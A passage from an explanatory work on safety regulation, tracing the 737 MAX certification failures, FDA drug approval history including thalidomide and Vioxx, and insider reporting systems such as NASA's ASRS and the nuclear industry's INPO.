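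The 737 MAX was an update of a 1960s design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) notes that the MAX was the twelfth version of the 737 and that the FAA certified it on 8 March 2017. Its engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier versions, so they tended to push the nose up when the plane was already climbing steeply. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

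MCAS relied on a vane on the side of the nose that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The plane had two vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single broken vane could set it off in normal flight. MCAS then tilted the stabiliser for about nine seconds. A pilot could reverse this with a switch on the control column, but if the vane still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds later.

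On 29 October 2018, the captain of a Lion Air flight from Jakarta countered MCAS more than 20 times before his plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### What the FAA knew

Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

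| Fact about the aircraft | What reached the FAA before the first crash |
|---|---|
| MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees | The figure was in Boeing's safety papers |
| The limit rose to 2.5 degrees in 2016 | Some flight test staff knew, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not |
| A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a 2012 simulator test | Boeing did not report the result |
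| A warning that the two vanes disagreed did not work on most of the planes | Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not report it |

The ten-second result mattered because Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who flew the older 737 would not need simulator training, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if they did need the training. According to an internal note from 2013, describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training.

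The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports on the main investigation, which lasted 18 months. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the report's five themes as production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment, conflicted representation and Boeing's influence over the FAA. "Conflicted representation" refers to the employees who acted for the FAA while Boeing paid them. Several of them knew of the ten-second result and did not report it. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report and Republican members did not endorse it, but it relies heavily on Boeing's own documents.

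Ignorance explains only some of the FAA's failures. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*, 2020). In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing rewrote the software, and the Ethiopian plane crashed three months later.

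### What has changed since the crashes

The FAA allowed the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. Its flight-control software, MCAS, now compares readings from both angle-of-attack vanes, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and can never move the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot counter it. Pilots must also train for MCAS in a simulator. The next month Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems, required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and introduced fines for managers who interfere with those employees.

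Boeing still chooses and pays these employees. In February 2024 an expert review ordered by Congress found that they could still face retaliation under Boeing's reorganised system. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. Stricter review of the design would not have caught this manufacturing fault. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the FAA's representatives to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

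That same month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new MAX planes, a job the FAA had taken over in 2019. Boeing and FAA inspectors would issue them in alternate weeks. The FAA had renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from mid-2025, so that authority remained in force in 2026.

### The case for delegation

The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He was defending his agency, so the estimate may be high. But aircraft contain so many specialised systems that a regulator would need experts in subjects that come up only once every few years. Such experts learn by designing aircraft, and manufacturers can pay them more. In January 2020 a panel appointed by the Transportation Department recommended keeping and improving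 the system of delegating certification work to manufacturers.

Flying has also become much safer while regulators have delegated. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a colleague calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. This shows that delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but not that it made flying safer, because engines, navigation, pilot training and accident investigation all improved over the same period.

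Company engineers are useful, but that does not settle who should select them or check their work. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more truthfully when factories could not choose their auditors and engineers repeated some of the auditors' readings. The FAA could likewise repeat a random sample of Boeing's tests with far fewer than 10,000 people, but it would still need enough skilled staff to recognise which design changes matter.

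### An expert office for Congress

Legislators can also be ignorant of a technology, and in 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise them. By the 1990s it had a budget of about $22 million a year and a permanent staff of about 140. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it.

A study by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began with a request from a congressional committee and took one to two years. OTA staff wrote the report with help from contractors and an advisory panel, which included companies, academics and public interest groups. The panel criticised drafts but did not have to agree on the text, so one member could not block an unwelcome finding. OTA set out several policies and their likely consequences without recommending one. Companies supplied information, but the office did not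 depend on them for its budget or its conclusions.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published about 750 reports, but it is hard to measure how much they improved legislation. Critics complained that reports sometimes came after Congress had voted, and that other bodies did similar work. Some Republicans thought the office favoured Democrats, especially after it published a paper in 1984 that cast doubt on whether President Reagan's missile defence plan could protect the population. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, but outside reviewers supported it.

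Republicans won both houses in 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own spending. They stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which closed in September 1995, though the law that created it remains in force. This saved about 1 per cent of the legislative branch's budget. Since 2019, a larger science team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has done some of the same work. OTA's independence from industry did not protect it from the politicians who funded it. It also had no inspection powers, so it could not have found the ten-second test in Boeing's files.

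### Do more inspections help?

A government could also send out more inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), a separate experiment from their study of auditors. They had the state pollution regulator inspect a random half of 960 factories much more often, at least as often as its own rules required. The regulator used its own staff but could not choose which factories received the extra inspections.

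The treated factories were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking the rules. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters among them or to impose costly penalties. Compliance rose only slightly, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

The probable reason is that the regulator already knew roughly where to look. Inspectors used local knowledge and earlier readings to choose factories for their ordinary visits, so they had already found many of the worst offenders, which were usually the only ones the regulator punished severely. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. That figure comes from a model of how the regulator and the factories behave, so it is less certain than the experimental results. Officials who choose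 whom to inspect can also spare their friends, but a regulator can limit this by keeping some visits random.

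## How did drug regulators gain the power to demand proof before sale?

An American drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and works before selling it. Under this rule, called premarket approval, officials can reject a drug if the company's evidence is poor, without having to discover a danger themselves. In 1906, officials could act only after a drug was on sale, and they had to prove in court that its seller had broken the law. Congress moved the burden of proof to drug makers in 1938 and increased it in 1962, both times after a drug had killed or deformed children. The rule has also kept useful drugs from patients, and economists still disagree about how much harm that did.

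### From labels to safety

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated drugs and false labels, and required makers to list eleven dangerous ingredients, including opium and alcohol. Junod notes in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that many makers stopped using such ingredients once they had to list them. But nobody had to test a drug before selling it. In 1911, in a case about a worthless cancer treatment, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act covered false statements about what was in a drug but not about what it could cure. Congress banned fraudulent claims about cures the next year, but the government had to prove that the seller knew they were false.

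A former shirt salesman sold Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed, as a treatment for diabetes, and some patients took it instead of insulin. He produced grateful letters from customers, and officials matched them with the same customers' death certificates. The letters helped to show that he believed in his product, and Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, records that the jury still found for him.

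In 1937 the chief chemist of the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, although medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

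Massengill's sale of Elixir Sulfanilamide was legal except for the product's name. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, explains that the FDA could seize the medicine only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", officials would have had no power to recover it. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they and local officials recovered 234 of the 240 gallons, but the other six caused all the deaths.

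In June 1938, Congress passed a drug bill that had been stuck there for five years, with an added section that required makers to send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. They had to test the drug by "all methods reasonably applicable", but Congress did not say which methods. Congress also assumed that most drugs would go on sale. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180, the company could start selling.

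### Frances Kelsey's incomplete file

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), the agency had only seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all the country's new drug applications. In September she received the William S. Merrell Company's application for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. In *Autobiographical Reflections*, Kelsey recalls that her supervisors gave it to her because she was new and it looked easy.

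Kelsey had 60 days to approve or reject the drug, but a reviewer could also declare an application incomplete and list what was missing. The company then had to resubmit it, which started another 60 days. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, Kelsey sent her first letter doing this on 10 November, as the time ran out.

All three reviewers had found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, read German and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations of the original maker's studies. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, pointed out that animals absorbed thalidomide poorly, so their survival after large doses did not show that the drug was safe for people who absorbed more of it. Kelsey objected that most of the 30 or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than scientific studies. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects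 catastrophe* quotes a note in which her husband, also a pharmacologist, described one section as "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon".

At this stage she thought only that Merrell had not shown thalidomide to be safe, not that it was dangerous. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking the drug for some time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it to her. In May she wrote to him that the company seemed to have known about the nerve damage without disclosing it forthrightly. He thought her letter slightly libellous.

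Kelsey then asked about pregnancy. If a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves, nine months of it might injure a fetus. Doctors had also recently learned that several other drugs harmed babies in ways they did not harm adults. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. The company offered to put a warning on the label but would not do a longer study.

Murray kept calling Kelsey. He told her that the company wanted thalidomide on sale before Christmas, the best season for sedatives. Warsh (2018) reports that Merrell had five tons of it waiting in American warehouses. In September 1961 Merrell brought its investigators to a meeting with the FDA. They criticized the delay until someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy and it became clear that nobody had the data.

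On 30 November Murray told the FDA that the German maker was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. In other countries, thousands of children had been born with missing or shortened limbs. Kelsey admits that she was surprised, because her objection had been theoretical. The 1938 law let the FDA keep thalidomide off the market because Merrell's evidence was incomplete. Under the 1906 law, Merrell could have sold the drug without sending the FDA any evidence, and officials could have acted only if it was adulterated or its label was false.

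Luck played a part. Kelsey suspects that Merrell prepared its application carelessly because it expected no trouble, and a better one might have passed before the letter about nerve damage appeared. The law also had a large gap, which let Merrell give thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called trials. Merrell told many of them that they need not keep careful records. Its first warning, in December 1961, went only to the few dozen investigators whose names the FDA already had. The FDA got the full list the following April. The agency eventually linked about 17 births in the United States to thalidomide, roughly half of them to pills from abroad and the rest to Merrell's supplies.

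### What Congress added in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices and misleading advertising. When the thalidomide story reached the newspapers in 1962, he added safety measures drafted by the FDA to his bill, and both houses passed it unanimously that October.

| Law | What officials could do before it | What they could do after it |
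|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Very little, as no federal law covered dangerous drugs generally | Seize adulterated or mislabelled drugs already on sale, if they could prove the offence |
| 1938 | Nothing about an untested poison with an accurate label | Hold back a new drug until its maker supplied evidence of safety, if they objected in time |
| 1962 | Nothing about a drug that was safe but useless | Keep every new drug off the market until they approved it, and demand evidence that it worked |

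Kelsey had stopped thalidomide with the powers the FDA already had, and proof that it worked as a sleeping pill would not have protected any children. Less famous parts of the law addressed the problems in the thalidomide case. They required companies to send the FDA their safety evidence before testing a drug on people. They also required doctors to get patients' consent, because the FDA's survey of Merrell's doctors had found that many patients did not know they were taking an experimental drug.

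According to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, Congress also told the agency to check whether the drugs it had cleared since 1938 worked. In the following decades, companies had to withdraw or relabel thousands of products.

### Reputation as a source of power

A small agency cannot repeat every company's trials, so it depends on companies expecting it to refuse bad ones. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's power comes mainly from its reputation for competence and vigilance. He told the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive that a reputation is a set of beliefs held by an audience, and that an organisation can present itself differently to each audience. Companies may fear the FDA while doctors trust its science and the public believes that it keeps them safe. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*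 recounts how Kirk Raab, who later ran the biotechnology company Genentech, compared the FDA to a soldier who had once kept him off an airstrip at gunpoint.

Carpenter argues that regulators worry less about pleasing the companies they deal with every day than about being embarrassed before the audiences that matter to them. There were grounds to suspect regulatory capture, in which FDA reviewers would give way to those companies. Kelsey heard that reviewers used to lunch with company representatives at expensive restaurants, and many left for jobs in the industry. But after 1962, the embarrassment officials most feared was another thalidomide. A reviewer who approves a harmful drug can expect to see its victims on television, but hardly anyone can name a patient who died because a good drug came late. Fear of embarrassment can therefore make the agency too cautious, even as it helps the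 agency resist companies.

The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any decision after the fact. A slow FDA decision can be put down to worry about safety, and a quick one to worry about patients who wanted the drug. The theory can predict decisions only if we know beforehand which audience officials fear most. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, praises the book's historical account in *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology) but finds it less helpful on what motivates regulators.

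### How many good drugs were lost?

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) is the best known attempt to measure the cost of the 1962 law. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Sam Peltzman, an economist, estimated what patients lost by not having the missing drugs and subtracted what they saved by not buying useless ones. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on Americans' drug spending. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he also found that the proportion of new drugs that were ineffective did not fall.

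Economists soon challenged his method, beginning with a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in the same journal. One difficulty is that he estimated the benefits of drugs from demand for them, yet people had bought all of the thousands of products that companies later withdrew or relabelled. Demand is a less reliable guide for drugs than for shoes, because many patients recover without treatment, and a doctor who sees a few dozen of them cannot tell whether the pill helped.

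The law's effect is also hard to isolate because other things changed at the same time. Thalidomide would have made companies more careful anyway. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, where the rules were looser, but the decline was steeper in the United States, which suggests the law caused only part of the American decline. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, also consider regulation a major reason for higher research costs. They found that innovation had become concentrated in large multinational companies, which could presumably bear those costs more easily.

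By the mid-1970s critics were complaining that the law had caused a "drug lag", slowing the arrival of new drugs and often making Americans wait for medicines already on sale in Europe. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent economics paper, finds very large benefits from the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020, and cites these benefits as further evidence that delay is harmful. But the vaccine makers had run controlled trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so the case supports reviewing evidence faster rather than doing without it.

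People with AIDS drew attention to the harm of waiting for proof. In the 1980s they had a fatal disease and almost no treatments, so the risk of an unproven drug seemed small to them. In October 1988 protesters from the group ACT UP blockaded the FDA's headquarters. The agency had already begun to relax its rules in 1987, when it started letting companies supply promising experimental drugs to patients with life-threatening illnesses and no alternative. In 1992 it formally began to approve some drugs on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the maker later ran a study to confirm that patients were better off. A company already selling the drug has less reason to finish that study quickly.

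### Fees and deadlines

Reviews were also slow because the FDA had too few reviewers. In 1992 Congress allowed it to charge drug companies fees and hire more staff, and in return the FDA promised to meet targets for review times. Meadows reports that the number of reviewers rose by 60 per cent. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In 1997 Congress shortened the target for ordinary drugs to ten months and kept it at six for urgent ones.

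The fees that drug companies pay the FDA differ from the payments that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits, because a company owes the money whatever the FDA decides and cannot hire a more lenient regulator. But the fee programme expires every five years, and the FDA discusses the next set of review targets with the industry before Congress renews it. Companies can therefore influence how fast reviewers must work.

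In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined new drugs that the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the agency was given review deadlines, approvals clustered in the last two months before them. Relias Media's *News Briefs* reports that companies later had to withdraw drugs approved in those two months, or add serious warnings, four to five times as often as drugs approved earlier or after the deadline. Difficult cases take longer, which might explain why these drugs did worse than those approved earlier, but not why they did worse than those that missed the deadline, which should have been the most difficult.

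The FDA disputed the result, as Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported at the time. Withdrawals are rare, so reclassifying a few drugs could change the numbers substantially. Even if the finding is right, it is evidence against the deadlines, not the extra reviewers. Carpenter and his colleagues wanted the FDA to rely more on staff and less on deadlines.

### What the trials missed about Vioxx

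Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999, was one of the drugs approved just before their deadlines. A Merck trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon found that it doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes in people who took it for more than 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

Trials before approval are usually too small and too short to detect such a risk. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients would have a heart attack in a normal year, and a drug doubles that risk. In a three-month trial with 1,000 people on the drug and 1,000 on a dummy pill, you would expect about five heart attacks in the first group and two or three in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. If a million people then take the drug for a year, it will cause 10,000 extra heart attacks. Their doctors will probably not suspect the drug, because older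 patients often have heart attacks anyway. Thalidomide's effects were easier to recognise because the deformities were so unusual.

There had been earlier signs. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004), David Graham of the FDA's drug safety office told a Senate committee that before Vioxx was approved, a Merck study had found nearly seven times the normal risk of heart attack, and that another trial had found five times the risk in 2000. Merck attributed the second result to the comparison painkiller, which it said protected the heart. Graham's own study of 1.39 million patients' records found that high doses of Vioxx tripled the risk. He said colleagues at the agency had pressed him to change his conclusions.

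Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and strokes in the United States, and that up to 40 per cent of these patients had died. He applied the risks from Merck's trials to everyone who took the drug, so the total is much less certain than the finding that the drug was dangerous. FDA officials defended their record at the hearing, and Merck's chief executive said the company had acted within four days of learning the final trial's results.

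The FDA had much less power once a drug was on sale. It could refuse to approve a drug because one study was missing, but after approval it generally had to negotiate new warnings with the maker and had little power to order another safety trial. Congress strengthened its powers in both areas in 2007. Carpenter's theory suggests that the FDA also delays action because an agency known for careful approvals will be embarrassed to reverse one.

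### What premarket approval needs

The first requirement is a test that both sides accept. In a controlled trial, researchers give some patients the drug and others a dummy pill or an existing treatment, usually assigning them at random. The groups then differ only by chance and by the treatment, so a large enough difference in their health can be attributed to the drug. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill used this method in the 1940s to test streptomycin against tuberculosis, when there wasn't enough of the drug for everyone. Congress could require "adequate and well-controlled" studies in 1962 because medical researchers already knew how to do them. Proposals to make AI companies seek approval for their models would need a test that is as widely accepted.

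The second is a rule that a product can't be sold until an official approves it. Under the 1938 law, a drug could reach the market because someone forgot a deadline, and Kelsey had heard that this happened once. The rule must also cover supplies that a company calls experimental, or the company can distribute the product widely while it waits for approval.

The regulator must also have the staff and support to say no. In 1960 the FDA paid doctors so little that it relied partly on recent graduates of hospital training who worked half days. Kelsey was still able to hold out for more than a year because chemists and pharmacologists also found faults in Merrell's application and her superiors supported her. Merrell could complain about her but had no other regulator to apply to.

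## What makes insiders report errors and dangers?

Frances Kelsey could refuse to approve thalidomide until Merrell sent better studies, but an official can only ask for evidence that somebody has written down. Pilots, reactor operators and accountants often know about a danger long before anyone records it. In the United States, pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA can avoid punishment, nuclear companies inspect one another and keep the results private, and employees who expose fraud against the government can collect a share of the money it recovers. Secrecy seems to make people franker about mistakes when they all want to prevent the next accident. It does little about a company that hides something on purpose, and the evidence for paying informants is better in such cases.

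### Why the crash investigator had to be separate

In 1967 Congress put a new accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. Investigators might therefore have to blame a crash on another part of their own department. In 1974 Congress made the Board a separate agency, explaining that investigators must be free to reach conclusions "critical of or adverse to" other agencies and their officials. A White House memo to President Ford, *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15223 Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1975), notes that the law also provided for "concurrent submission" of the Board's budget and legislative proposals to Congress and the White House. The president's staff therefore could not quietly change them before Congress saw them.

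The Board can inspect and test wreckage, demand documents and make witnesses testify, but it cannot ground an aircraft, fine an airline or write a rule. It can only recommend changes, though the Secretary of Transportation must answer its recommendations in writing and give reasons for refusing one. By August 2024 it had issued more than 15,500 recommendations. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* reports that recipients carried out 82 per cent of the roughly 12,700 recommendations the Board had closed. That rate is high for a body that cannot enforce its recommendations, but it excludes those still open and counts a new warning label the same as a redesigned tail.

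The NTSB's independence mattered after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in January 2025, killing 67 people. The FAA designed the helicopter routes and employed the controllers. Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?* notes that the Board's report a year later faulted the FAA and made 50 recommendations. FAA records had shown 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in just over three years. An FAA investigator might have found the same records, but would have had to tell superiors that they had overlooked this evidence.

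The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report as evidence in a suit for damages. If the Board's finding of cause could decide a claim worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a manufacturer would have reason to fight over every sentence and keep its engineers away from investigators. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011) applies the ban to reports that contain the Board's view of the probable cause. The rules also aim to preserve the Board's impartiality and spare its staff from giving opinions in private lawsuits. Lawyers can generally still use the factual records and hire their own experts to interpret them, but the line between usable facts and barred reports is not always clear. In a case described in Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, a judge struck out a Board report,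 and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, over the objection that the factual information was admissible.

The Board also depends on companies for expertise, because it has too few specialists to understand every aircraft. It lets manufacturers and airlines help gather the facts, but not decide the cause. *Fly By*, by the journalists Featherston and Sterman, reports doubts about whether an investigation that relies on this help is independent. The FAA has the same difficulty with Boeing's engineers, but the Board has less to lose by contradicting them because it never approved the aircraft.

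### Flight 514 and the pilots' reports

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a controller's clearance as they approached Dulles airport near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. NASA (2001) recounts that the United pilots discovered this after landing and told their company, which warned all its other pilots but had no means of warning TWA's.

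The Board recommended a national system for reporting such incidents, and the FAA started one on 30 April 1975. The FAA promised on its form to take no disciplinary action over an incident reported within five days. But pilots who reported their own mistakes were admitting them to the agency that could suspend their licences.

A hypothetical example shows why the promise was not enough. Suppose a pilot strays from his assigned altitude and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the FAA will find out and suspend him for 60 days. If he keeps quiet, his expected loss is three days of flying. If he confesses, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the FAA will find a reason to break its promise, his expected loss is six days. If he can instead confess to an agency that has no power over his licence and will not pass on his name, confessing does not add to his risk.

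The FAA therefore agreed in August 1975 to let NASA receive and analyse the reports. According to *Aviation Safety Report System* (2010), this was meant to protect reporters' anonymity and get more reports. NASA had researchers who studied human error, and it did not enforce rules or investigate accidents. The FAA also credits an advisory committee from across aviation, which helped design the system from the start. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work on 15 April 1976.

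A pilot writes down what happened and why. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, remove anything that could identify the reporter. They return the strip that carries the pilot's name, stamped with the date, so the pilot has proof of reporting and NASA keeps no record of who it was. The FAA never receives the original, but it may learn of the mistake in another way, for example from radar. It will then waive the penalty under conditions that NASA lists:

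1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the past five years.
4. The pilot reported within ten days.

The time limit used to run from the event, which was hard on pilots who learned of a mistake only when an inspector called weeks later. It now runs from when the pilot knew or should have known of the mistake, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. The waiver also covers less than many pilots suppose. Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a law firm's guide, says that the finding of a violation stays on the pilot's record and only the punishment is waived. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them.

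### What two million reports can and cannot measure

*NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) records 1,464 reports in the system's first three months. From these NASA sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards. It got 108 replies, and in 70 of those cases someone was taking action. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) says that the yearly total rose from about 3,000 reports to 32,000. It is now over 100,000. *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (NASA, 1996) says that NASA had handled more than 338,000 reports without breaching any reporter's confidentiality. That record probably did more for pilots' trust than the text of the waiver.

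By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA says the reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from chatting during take-off and landing, and to training that teaches crew members to question one another. Researchers have also used the reports to study fatigue, runway incursions and interference from 5G phone signals. A pilot who has just avoided an accident can explain what they were thinking, which investigators often have to infer when a pilot has died. Reynard, who ran the system, adds in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that human error stood out more as aircraft and equipment improved.

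The reports cannot show how often anything happens. Suppose pilots make 100 errors in a year and report 10 per cent of them. The next year they make 80 but report 25 per cent, because their union has encouraged them to. NASA receives 20 reports instead of 10, although flying has become safer. In February 2026 airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports and mechanics sent 260, but this does not mean that mechanics make few mistakes. Pilots have reason to report, because they have licences to protect and their errors show up on radar.

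Charles Billings, who helped to set up NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), accepted that people under-report but was not sure that this was the critical problem (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*). A single good account of a confusing chart is enough to get it redrawn. He may have been right to worry more about what happens to a report afterwards. In 1976 NASA sent out a bulletin for every 11 reports, whereas in February 2026 it issued 36 alerts, one for every 246. Many of the newer reports presumably describe known problems, but the figures would look similar if the staff had fallen behind.

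NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Air safety has improved since 1976, but with too many other causes to estimate the number from that improvement. Pilots can report only what they see, so a pilot could describe a 737 MAX pitching down for no apparent reason, but not the simulator test in Boeing's files.

### How nuclear companies grade each other

In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the American companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they feared that another accident at any plant would close every plant. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, a presidential inquiry, considered INPO as a model for the oil industry and described how it worked in 2010.

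INPO inspected each of the 66 plant sites every two years. A team of about 20 studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks at the site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 months or more, and the rest were engineers from other companies who joined for that inspection only. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how managers reacted to bad news. INPO paid its staff industry salaries, so it did not lose its best people to the companies it inspected.

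Each site got a grade from 1, the best, to 5.

| Grade | Share of sites | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | Public praise at the industry's annual dinner |
| 2 | 40 to 50% | No special attention |
| 3 or 4 | 10 to 15% | Closer attention from INPO; for a 4, the chief executive had to explain it to the others on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | Shutdown |

Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive with a poor plant had to face the other executives, who alone could fully judge his excuses and whose own businesses his plant put at risk. The industry's mutual insurer could read the grades but not copy them, and it charged better plants lower premiums. It also required companies to belong to INPO or prove equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried to do without INPO. Like the Hartford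 company with its boilers, the insurer would have to pay if an inspection missed something.

Outside that room, INPO told only the managers of the site. It posted lessons, without the plant's name, on a private website for its members. It met the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and was supposed to tell the agency about serious problems at particular plants.

### Peach Bottom and the public's right to know

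From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep at work. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections. According to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, an INPO study a year later found that the owner's performance was still declining. Yet the plant ran until 31 March 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut down.

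The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the order. The NRC, testifying to the Senate in February 1988, instead emphasized that in March 1987 it had confirmed allegations that operators were sleeping in the control room. It said this was pervasive, had gone on for some time and was known to their supervisors. Both INPO's concerns and the NRC's findings may have played a part. But on either account, the chief executive had heard from his peers for more than two years without fixing the problem, and a regulator who could close the plant had to step in.

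The owner then needed a plan to restart the plant, and a panel of industry experts that INPO had convened condemned the first version. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO's president, Zack Pate, called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". Executives elsewhere concluded that INPO could end a career, although it did so only once the case was public.

The argument for confidential grades is that publicity would make inspections useless. A manager who expects to read his grade in a newspaper will tell his staff to be careful what they say, and an engineer on loan from another company will hesitate to write that a plant is badly run. INPO worried about regulators as well as reporters, and its president complained to the NRC about "inappropriate regulatory use" of figures on plant performance (Taylor, 1989, *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of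 Performance Indicators*).

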